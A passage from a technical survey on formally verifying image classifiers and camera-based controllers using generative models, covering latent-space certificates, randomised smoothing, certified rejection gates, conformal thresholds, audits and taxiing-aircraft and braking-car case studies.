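Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid the reconstruction error by leaving the decoder out of the proof. They split the classifier into its first layers h and remaining layers t, so that f(x) = t(h(x)). After h they add a small encoding head e that maps the features h(x) to a latent code. The head must be invertible, so that e⁻¹ recovers the features from the code exactly. They train a decoder with the head, but use it only to shape the latent space and to turn counterexamples into images.

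The verifier then takes a region Z of codes and proves that

t(e⁻¹(c)) = A for every code c in Z.

A gate for this certificate computes the code c = e(h(x)) of a real input x and accepts x if c lies in Z. Since e⁻¹(c) = h(x), every accepted input satisfies f(x) = t(h(x)) = t(e⁻¹(c)) = A. The code comes from x itself, so the proof has no residual and needs no pixel tolerance. The gate takes one pass through h and e, with no search.

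The verifier has much less to process. On the turning heads, it proved between 88 and 99 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples for the rest. The proofs took 0.4 to 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 7 to 35 seconds with the two smaller decoders. The method also worked for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 classifiers of traffic signs and three-dimensional objects, because the depth of h does not affect the verifier.

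With this gate, the region Z no longer describes the points that the generator makes. In the two-dimensional example, let the first layer compute the single number x1 − 4·x2, let the head leave it unchanged, and let Z run from 0.5 to 3. The gate correctly accepts (1.2, 0.1), with the code 0.8, and rejects (1.2, 0.4), with the code −0.4. But it also accepts (−2, −0.9), a point far from anything G produces, with the code 1.6. The certificate is still true for this input, since f assigns it class A. An input of class B that the first layers mistake for class A would also pass.

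Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge a related gap. Some images in Z may not show the intended variation, and some images that do show it may have codes outside Z. To check this, they rendered intermediate views and measured how far the views' codes lay from the segment between the codes of the two end views. The distances were small in most cases but not zero, so a real photograph of a half-turned head will almost never have a code exactly on the certified segment.

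A gate would need a region with some thickness, and such regions are much harder to certify. When Hanspal and Lomuscio allowed every latent number to vary at once, the largest variation they could verify was 0.01, and they could verify it in fewer than 10% of cases. This approach in effect moves the tolerance from pixel space to latent space, which has 32 dimensions instead of 12,288, so better verifiers or differently trained classifiers might make the tolerance large enough.

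Their decoder's images did not always reproduce the errors that the verifier found. Only 34% of the verifier's counterexample codes for the face classifier decoded to an image that the classifier got wrong, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search starting from the failed codes raised the shares to 100% and 92%.

### Smoothing the whole pipeline

Randomised smoothing can certify any function from inputs to answers by running it many times on noisy copies of the input, without access to its internals. Hu and colleagues contrast its probabilistic guarantees with the deterministic ones of Lipschitz networks. A gate, its inversion search, its reformer and its classifier together form such a function if "reject" counts as an answer. The search may start from random codes, as long as each run draws fresh ones.

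Let the smoothed system return the answer that is most likely when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of x. If that answer has probability at least p, with p above one half, a standard theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter says that the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within the Euclidean distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16.

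We have to estimate p from a limited number of runs. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 2.46·σ. Certifying a radius of 3.2 on digits from 1,000 runs would then require σ = 1.3. Noise that large on pixels between 0 and 1 hides most digits, so the runs would no longer agree.

A reformer may help because the generator removes much of the noise before the image reaches the classifier. However, search-based designs require a lot of computation. At its usual settings, Defense-GAN would need two million forward and backward passes per image for 1,000 runs.

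Smoothing removes the attacks on the search, including the ones that broke Defense-GAN, for any input whose radius is at least as large as the attacker's change. The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, not to a single run, and it holds with high probability instead of certainty. It does not cover inputs farther away. For example, a latent-space certificate may cover a head turning from front to profile, but the smoothed system's radius around a frontal photograph will not reach the profile. The latent-space certificate is not used to calculate that radius.

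### Rejecting what the classifier cannot certify

A gate can also use the classifier's own certificates instead of a generator. It accepts x if a verifier or a Lipschitz bound proves that f gives the same answer throughout the ball of radius r around x, and rejects x otherwise.

The gate resists changes of up to 2r. Suppose it accepts an ordinary image x with the correct answer A, and an attacker moves x to x', at most 2r away. If the gate accepted x' with a different answer B, the midpoint between x and x' would have to receive both answers, which is impossible. The attacker can therefore make the gate reject x' but can't make it accept a wrong answer.

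With a Lipschitz bound L on the margin, the test is M(x) > L·r, which takes one forward pass but rejects some ordinary images. Tramèr gives an example on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues had certified 39% of images for changes of up to 4/255 in the infinity norm. Used as a gate, their classifier would answer correctly on those 39% and resist changes of up to 8/255, but it would reject or misclassify the rest even without an attack.

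Sheikholeslami and colleagues designed a detector specifically for provable rejection. It reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, while the best certified classifier reached 33% at 8/255, half that distance. The detector therefore did no better than the simple conversion would allow, although it runs efficiently.

### What a strong gate implies

The conversion also works in the other direction, and this gives a test for claims about any gate, including one based on reconstruction error. Tramèr proves that a detector robust at distance ε implies a classifier robust at ε/2. A detector is robust on an ordinary input x if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε of x. The implied classifier handles an input x' in three steps:

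1. Run the detector on x'. If it accepts, return its answer.
2. If it rejects, search for an input within ε/2 of x' that the detector accepts, and return the answer for that input.
3. If no such input exists, return a random class.

Suppose an attacker has moved x to x', at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x', its answer is correct. If it rejects x', the search in the second step always succeeds, because x is an accepted input within ε/2 of x'. The search may find a different input, which is also within ε/2 of x' and so within ε of x. The detector accepts that input, so its answer on it must be correct.

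Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The digit figures fit this pattern. A typical digit is 6.4 away from a digit of another class, and an attacker could submit that other digit, so a detector that accepts both cannot resist a change of 6.4. The limit is therefore 6.4 with rejection and 3.2 without it.

Tramèr doubts that detectors can be much better than practical classifiers, even though the implied classifier can be extremely slow because its second step searches an entire ball for an accepted input. Nobody has found a way to make a classifier more robust with unlimited computing at classification time, and the evidence suggests that training data limits robustness. The conversion needs no extra data because it uses the trained detector as it is.

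For a sound reconstruction-error gate, the slow step of the implied classifier is the same search the gate already runs. An input accepted with the code z lies within τ of G(z), so an accepted input exists within ε/2 of x' exactly when some certified code gives an output within τ + ε/2 of x'. The classifier can therefore run the gate's inversion with the tolerance raised to τ + ε/2 and return the label of the region it finds. If the inversion is good enough to make the gate work, it is probably good enough for the classifier, so a strong gate would imply a robust classifier of about the same speed.

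The two-dimensional example shows this with the generators for both classes and a tolerance of 0.24. The ordinary input (1.2, 0.2) has the answer A. Moving it by less than 0.56 never brings it within 0.24 of the range for class B, so the gate either answers A or rejects. In general, an input with reconstruction error e is safe against changes smaller than D − τ − e, which here is 1 − 0.24 − 0.2 = 0.56. With ε = 0.55, the implied classifier resists changes of up to 0.275. If an attacker moves the input to (1.2, 0.45), the gate rejects it. The classifier then searches for a generated output within 0.24 + 0.275 = 0.515 and returns A, because (1.2, 0) is 0.45 away and the range for class B is 0.55 away.

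Tramèr applied the reduction to 14 published detectors, none of which came with a proof. Where the designers gave only error rates, he calculated the implied robust accuracy by subtracting the false rejection rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Miller and colleagues claimed at least 75% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 detector against Euclidean changes of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, compared with 30% for the best classifier.

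Raghuram and colleagues claimed 74% on digits for changes of 8.9, but a change that large can turn a typical digit into one of another class, so their adaptive attack must have missed most of what an attacker could do. Later attacks broke several of the 14 detectors, as the reduction would have suggested.

Passing the test is weak evidence in a gate's favour. Samangouei and colleagues reported that Defense-GAN achieved up to 98.9% accuracy on digits under white-box changes of 0.3 per pixel. Under the reduction, a claim of robust detection at 0.3 would imply a classifier robust at 0.15. That would not have looked suspicious, because a classifier trained on attacked digits had already achieved 94% at 0.25. Yet later attacks reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to between 3% and 5%.

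## Statistical guarantees for inputs not chosen by an attacker

With current generators, a sound gate for photographs would probably reject most ordinary inputs. If the inputs come from an ordinary camera rather than an attacker, a limit on how often the system fails may be enough, and held-out data can provide one.

### A threshold with a known false rejection rate

Suppose a gate should reject at most 1% of ordinary inputs. The designer collects 999 ordinary inputs that were not used to train the generator, computes their reconstruction errors, and uses the 990th smallest as the threshold. The gate then rejects a new input from the same source with probability at most 1%.

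If all 1,000 inputs come from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when sorted with the other 999 from smallest to largest. The gate rejects the new input only if its error exceeds the 990th smallest of the others, which puts it in one of the last ten places. The chance of that is 10/1,000, and ties can only lower it.

This is the conformal rule. For n calibration inputs and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest error, where

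k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

The rule works for any distribution of errors and any inversion search, however poor, as long as the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. MagNet lets each digit detector reject five of 5,000 validation images. This sets the threshold one rank too low and gives a rejection rate of 6/5,001, or 0.12%, instead of the intended 0.1%.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With one particular set of 999 inputs, the gate's long-run rejection rate usually lies between 0.5% and 1.7%.

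Like MagNet's rule, the conformal rule does not depend on the classifier. Let q be the conformal threshold and τ the largest tolerance that the certificate supports. If q is at most τ, the gate can use q, and the certificate covers every input the gate accepts. If q is larger than τ, a gate that uses q accepts some inputs the certificate does not cover, and the designer needs to know how often those inputs cause failures.

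### Auditing the accepted inputs

An audit can bound that rate. The designer freezes the whole system, draws new inputs from the source, and counts the failures, meaning inputs that the gate accepts but that violate the certified property. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures among 3,000 independent inputs is (1 − p)^3000. For p = 0.1%, this is just under 5%. So if the audit finds no failures, the failure rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. One failure would raise the bound to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%.

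These rates are shares of all inputs, including those the gate rejects. If the gate accepts only 1,800 of the 3,000 inputs and none of those 1,800 fails, the bound on the failure rate among accepted inputs is 0.17%.

An audit, like the gate, is useful only for claims that the designer cannot check by running f once. To audit whether the answers are true, the designer needs inputs with known answers. To audit whether an attribute detector gives the same answer as a head turns, the designer needs 3,000 heads, each photographed from several angles. 3,000 photographs of 30 heads give only 30 independent cases, and no failures among 30 cases bounds the failure rate at 9.5%. Consecutive frames from one video are not independent cases either.

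The audit also has to come last. If the designer finds a failure, adjusts the threshold, and counts again on the same inputs, the bound no longer holds.

### How an attacker or a new environment breaks the bounds

Both bounds apply to inputs from the same source as the calibration and audit inputs. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the ordinary inputs are (z, r), with z spread evenly from 1 to 3 and r spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, and the gate has a tolerance of 0.5. For these inputs, x1 − 4·x2 is at least 0.6, so f always assigns class A and an audit finds no failures. If an attacker submits (1.2, 0.4) every time, the failure rate is 100%.

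The gate can fail without an attacker. If a knock makes the sensor add 0.3 to every second coordinate, the gate still accepts every input, but f assigns about 11% of them to class B. With a sound tolerance of 0.24, the gate would reject 80% of these inputs, and f would assign the rest to class A. With a conformal threshold, which would be about 0.1, it would reject them all. But a change in the environment can also make reconstruction errors smaller, as blurring did for the autoencoder described earlier, and then even a tight threshold does not help.

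If the probability of every set of inputs changes by at most δ, the bounds on false rejections and on failures rise by at most δ. An attacker who supplies 2% of the inputs can therefore raise the failure rate from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

Controllers that act on camera images suit statistical guarantees because most of what a camera sees is not an attack. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A fixed formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle. The images come from a flight simulator and have only 8 by 16 grey pixels.

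The generator takes the distance, the heading error and two latent numbers, which are meant to capture variations such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulator images, connected it to the controller, and divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angles the controller can output for any state in the cell and any latent code. The equations of motion then give every cell the aircraft could reach next.

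Repeating this step proved two properties:

- The aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. The result is inconclusive for some starting states near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.
- If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

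Both proofs cover only images that the generator can produce from latent codes with values between −0.8 and 0.8. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on values from −1 to 1, but codes near the ends of that range often produced images with artefacts, so they left them out. A designer could make almost any proof succeed by leaving out difficult codes, so it is important to check that the remaining codes still represent the images the aircraft will see.

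For this they used a recall metric, the share of training images that lie within a chosen Euclidean distance of a generated image. To find the generated image closest to each training image, they fixed the position and heading at the values recorded for that training image and used the verifier to search over the two latent variables. With only two variables to search, the verifier can find the minimum distance with almost no error.

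The metric distinguished good generators from bad ones. Katz and colleagues needed a network small enough for the verifier to handle, so they trained one to copy a larger GAN and another directly against the GAN's discriminator. The copy came closer to the training images, while the other network left out large parts of the centreline dashes. Even the copy's worst match only showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. Cutting the latent range did not noticeably reduce recall.

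However, the proof does not account for these distances. Katz and colleagues suggest that future work combine the generator's variations with noise, which would amount to adding a residual. They also measured recall on the generator's training images, and the generator may have larger errors on new images. A conformal threshold would need held-out images.

### Measurements that can and cannot serve as a tolerance

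Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, also verified a vision network on generated images. The network estimates a car's distance from a lane marker, and an estimate counts as correct if it is within 0.25 of the true distance. They call the result global correctness "modulo the learned decoder". The decoder matched its 10,000 training images with a structural similarity index (SSIM) of 0.823. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and patterns, and equals 1 for identical images. It is not a norm of the residual, so a verifier cannot use 0.823 as τ.

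Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, put the decoder of a variational autoencoder in front of a classifier so that verifiers would ignore images unlike the training data. One property says that if the classifier calls an image a sneaker, it must rank sandal above shirt. With a very small decoder (two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 units), one verifier completed 25 proofs. Toledo and colleagues did not expect any proofs for the classifier alone, and got none. They ran each tool five times on each of 20 properties, so the 25 proofs may represent only five different properties.

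Toledo and colleagues limit each latent number to between −c and c, and say that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution. That is the probability that one normally distributed number falls within the range, so it describes the codes and the images generated from them. The experiments used c = 3, which includes about 99.5% of the codes for a decoder that takes two latent numbers, but the share of real clothing photographs near the resulting images could be much lower. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that verification requires a model that includes every feasible input, and that how to show a learned model is faithful needs further study.

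Fijalkow and Gupta likewise assumed that a generator produces a wide variety of images, almost all of them realistic. They asked people to check whether the images were realistic, but relied on the success of GANs in general to support the assumption of variety, which matters more for a gate.

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) gives a definition that does fit a gate. A perturbation set S(x) contains the altered versions of x that a generator can produce, such as the same scene in different light. For a real pair of an image x and its altered version x̃, the set has an approximation error of at most δ if some x' in S(x) satisfies

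d(x', x̃) < δ,

where d is the chosen distance. A ball around x contains every change up to its radius, so it has an approximation error of zero for those changes. A learned set usually does not.

The paper also requires S(x) to give real changes sufficient likelihood, because a set could otherwise contain a real change only at a code that almost never occurs. For a deterministic certificate, the approximation error is enough if the code lies in the certified region. If a designer measures this error on 999 held-out pairs and sets δ to the 990th smallest value, a new pair has an error of at most δ with at least 99% probability. When it does, a verifier that includes residuals up to δ covers the pair's altered image.

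### Complete proofs with inaccurate generators

Later work has made proofs about image-based controllers much tighter. For the taxiing aircraft, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) uses an exact analysis of the network that tracks which steering angles belong to which positions and headings, then a separate algorithm to compute where the aircraft can move. It does this for two control steps before rounding the result to whole cells. The method of Katz and colleagues loses the link between position and steering angle and rounds after every step, so it overestimates the reachable region. The new method shrank the final region from 661 cells to 240.

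Cai and colleagues also verified a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle, using 32 by 32 grey images. They divided the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulations found unsafe behaviour in 3,463 cells, and the verifier proved 2,669 safe, leaving 3,868 undecided. They note that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, used the same generator to decide all the remaining cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics card. One of their methods works backwards from the collision states to find which earlier states could lead to them.

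They also measured how well the generators match held-out simulator images. Their own generator, which they call a world model, uses latent variables with a physical meaning, such as lighting. The table shows their root-mean-square errors converted to Euclidean distances, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Task and image | Generator | Parameters | Root-mean-square error | Euclidean distance |
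|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, 8 × 16 grey | Katz and colleagues | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.46 |
| Taxiing, 8 × 16 grey | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.36 |
| Braking, 32 × 32 grey | Cai and colleagues | 430,000 | 0.186 | 6.0 |
| Braking, 32 × 32 grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 5.3 |
| Braking, 32 × 32 colour | Cai and colleagues | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 10.6 |
| Braking, 32 × 32 colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 6.5 |

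The proof for the grey braking task is complete, but the generator's typical error is 19% of the brightness range. Akinwande and colleagues found that the GANs reproduce a scene's average brightness but lose its structure. The measured error may be too high, since a different latent code might give a closer image than the one compared. It is still far larger than the error for taxiing, so the easy runway scene is a poor guide to how well generators reproduce road scenes.

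The world models are more accurate and much smaller, which also helps the verifier. With the colour version, the verifier had decided over 80% of cells after 550 hours, but Akinwande and colleagues had replaced the benchmark's attention-based vision network with a simpler convolutional one. They write that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces.

### Putting a probability on the gap

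The conformal rule could provide a statistical guarantee. The simulator records the aircraft's true position and heading, so a designer can measure the distance from each image to the closest generated image for that state. During operation, the true state is unknown, so a gate can only compare the image with generated images from all states.

A limit on single images is not enough, because a run contains many of them. At one image per second, a 16-second run has 16 images, and if each has a 1% chance of exceeding the tolerance, up to 16% of runs could contain an image that the proof does not cover. It is better to treat each run as one case:

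1. Record 999 complete runs with the controller steering.
2. For each run, keep the largest distance between any image and the closest generated image for the true state.
3. Set τ to the 990th smallest of these 999 values.
4. Repeat the proof with residuals of up to τ added to every generated image.

With a probability of at least 99%, every image in a new run from the same source is then within τ, and the proof applies to the whole run. Images within a run may depend on each other in any way. The last step is the hard one, because the verifier has to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway despite the residuals. Such a proof seems infeasible for the braking car, where errors are around 6.

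Measuring the gap differently might avoid this. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the controller's actions on real and generated images. Its generator produces one image for each state, without latent variables, and its training penalises differences in both pixels and the controller's action.

In a task where a car has to climb a hill, training on pixels alone gave an average action error of 0.248, and adding the second penalty, on actions, reduced it to 0.018. The average deviation between runs with real and with generated images fell from 3.05% to 0.07% of the range of possible states. The mean squared pixel error rose slightly, from 0.0023 to 0.0029. Two generators can therefore have similar reconstruction errors but differ greatly in how well they predict the controller's behaviour.

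This suggests calibrating the largest action error in each run instead of the largest pixel distance. If that error is at most *a* with 99% probability, the verifier only has to widen each range of possible actions by *a* in both directions. A single number then replaces a residual of 9,216 pixel values, the size of Geng and colleagues' images. But *a* is valid for only one controller, while a pixel tolerance can serve any controller whose runs produce similar images. This bound also gives no protection against attackers, who can cause a large action error with a small change in the pixels.

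Geng and colleagues measured run deviations from 20 starting states. If those states were a random sample of the ones the system will encounter, the largest of the 20 deviations would bound the deviation of a new run with probability 20/21 (about 95%). They report averages and leave a statistical bound to future work. On the braking car, the most realistic of their four tasks, their generator was only slightly better than a GAN, with an average deviation of 4.45% compared with 5.26%.

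### Monitoring the gap during operation

A gate can keep measuring reconstruction errors after deployment, so it can detect changes that calibration beforehand cannot. If it rejects 1% of ordinary inputs, the chance of five or more rejections among 100 independent inputs is about 0.3%, so five would be a reasonable alarm level. If the calibration set happened to give too low an estimate and the real rate is 1.7%, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. Frames from one run are not independent, so a monitor for a vehicle should count runs with rejections.

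This alarm detects only changes that increase the error. Blur can reduce it, so the monitor should also raise an alarm when errors fall below a second threshold, set at the low end of the calibration errors. Some harmful changes may leave the errors the same, and detecting those requires new labelled data.

The proof by Katz and colleagues also allows a monitor that does not need the generator, because the proof uses the images only to limit the steering angle in each cell. If a second sensor, such as satellite positioning, reliably narrows the aircraft's state down to a few cells, the monitor can check that the controller's angle lies within the proved range for all of them. As long as it does, the proof holds for the real aircraft whatever the camera shows, even if an attacker controls the image. This works only if the second sensor is precise enough, because an aircraft left of the centreline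 has to steer right and one right of it has to steer left. If the possible cells include both sides, there may be no steering angle within the range for all of them.

The system also needs a safe response to a rejection. A photo classifier can return no answer when the gate rejects an input, but an aircraft flying at 5 metres per second keeps moving. The proof has to cover the aircraft's motion while it stops or a pilot takes control.
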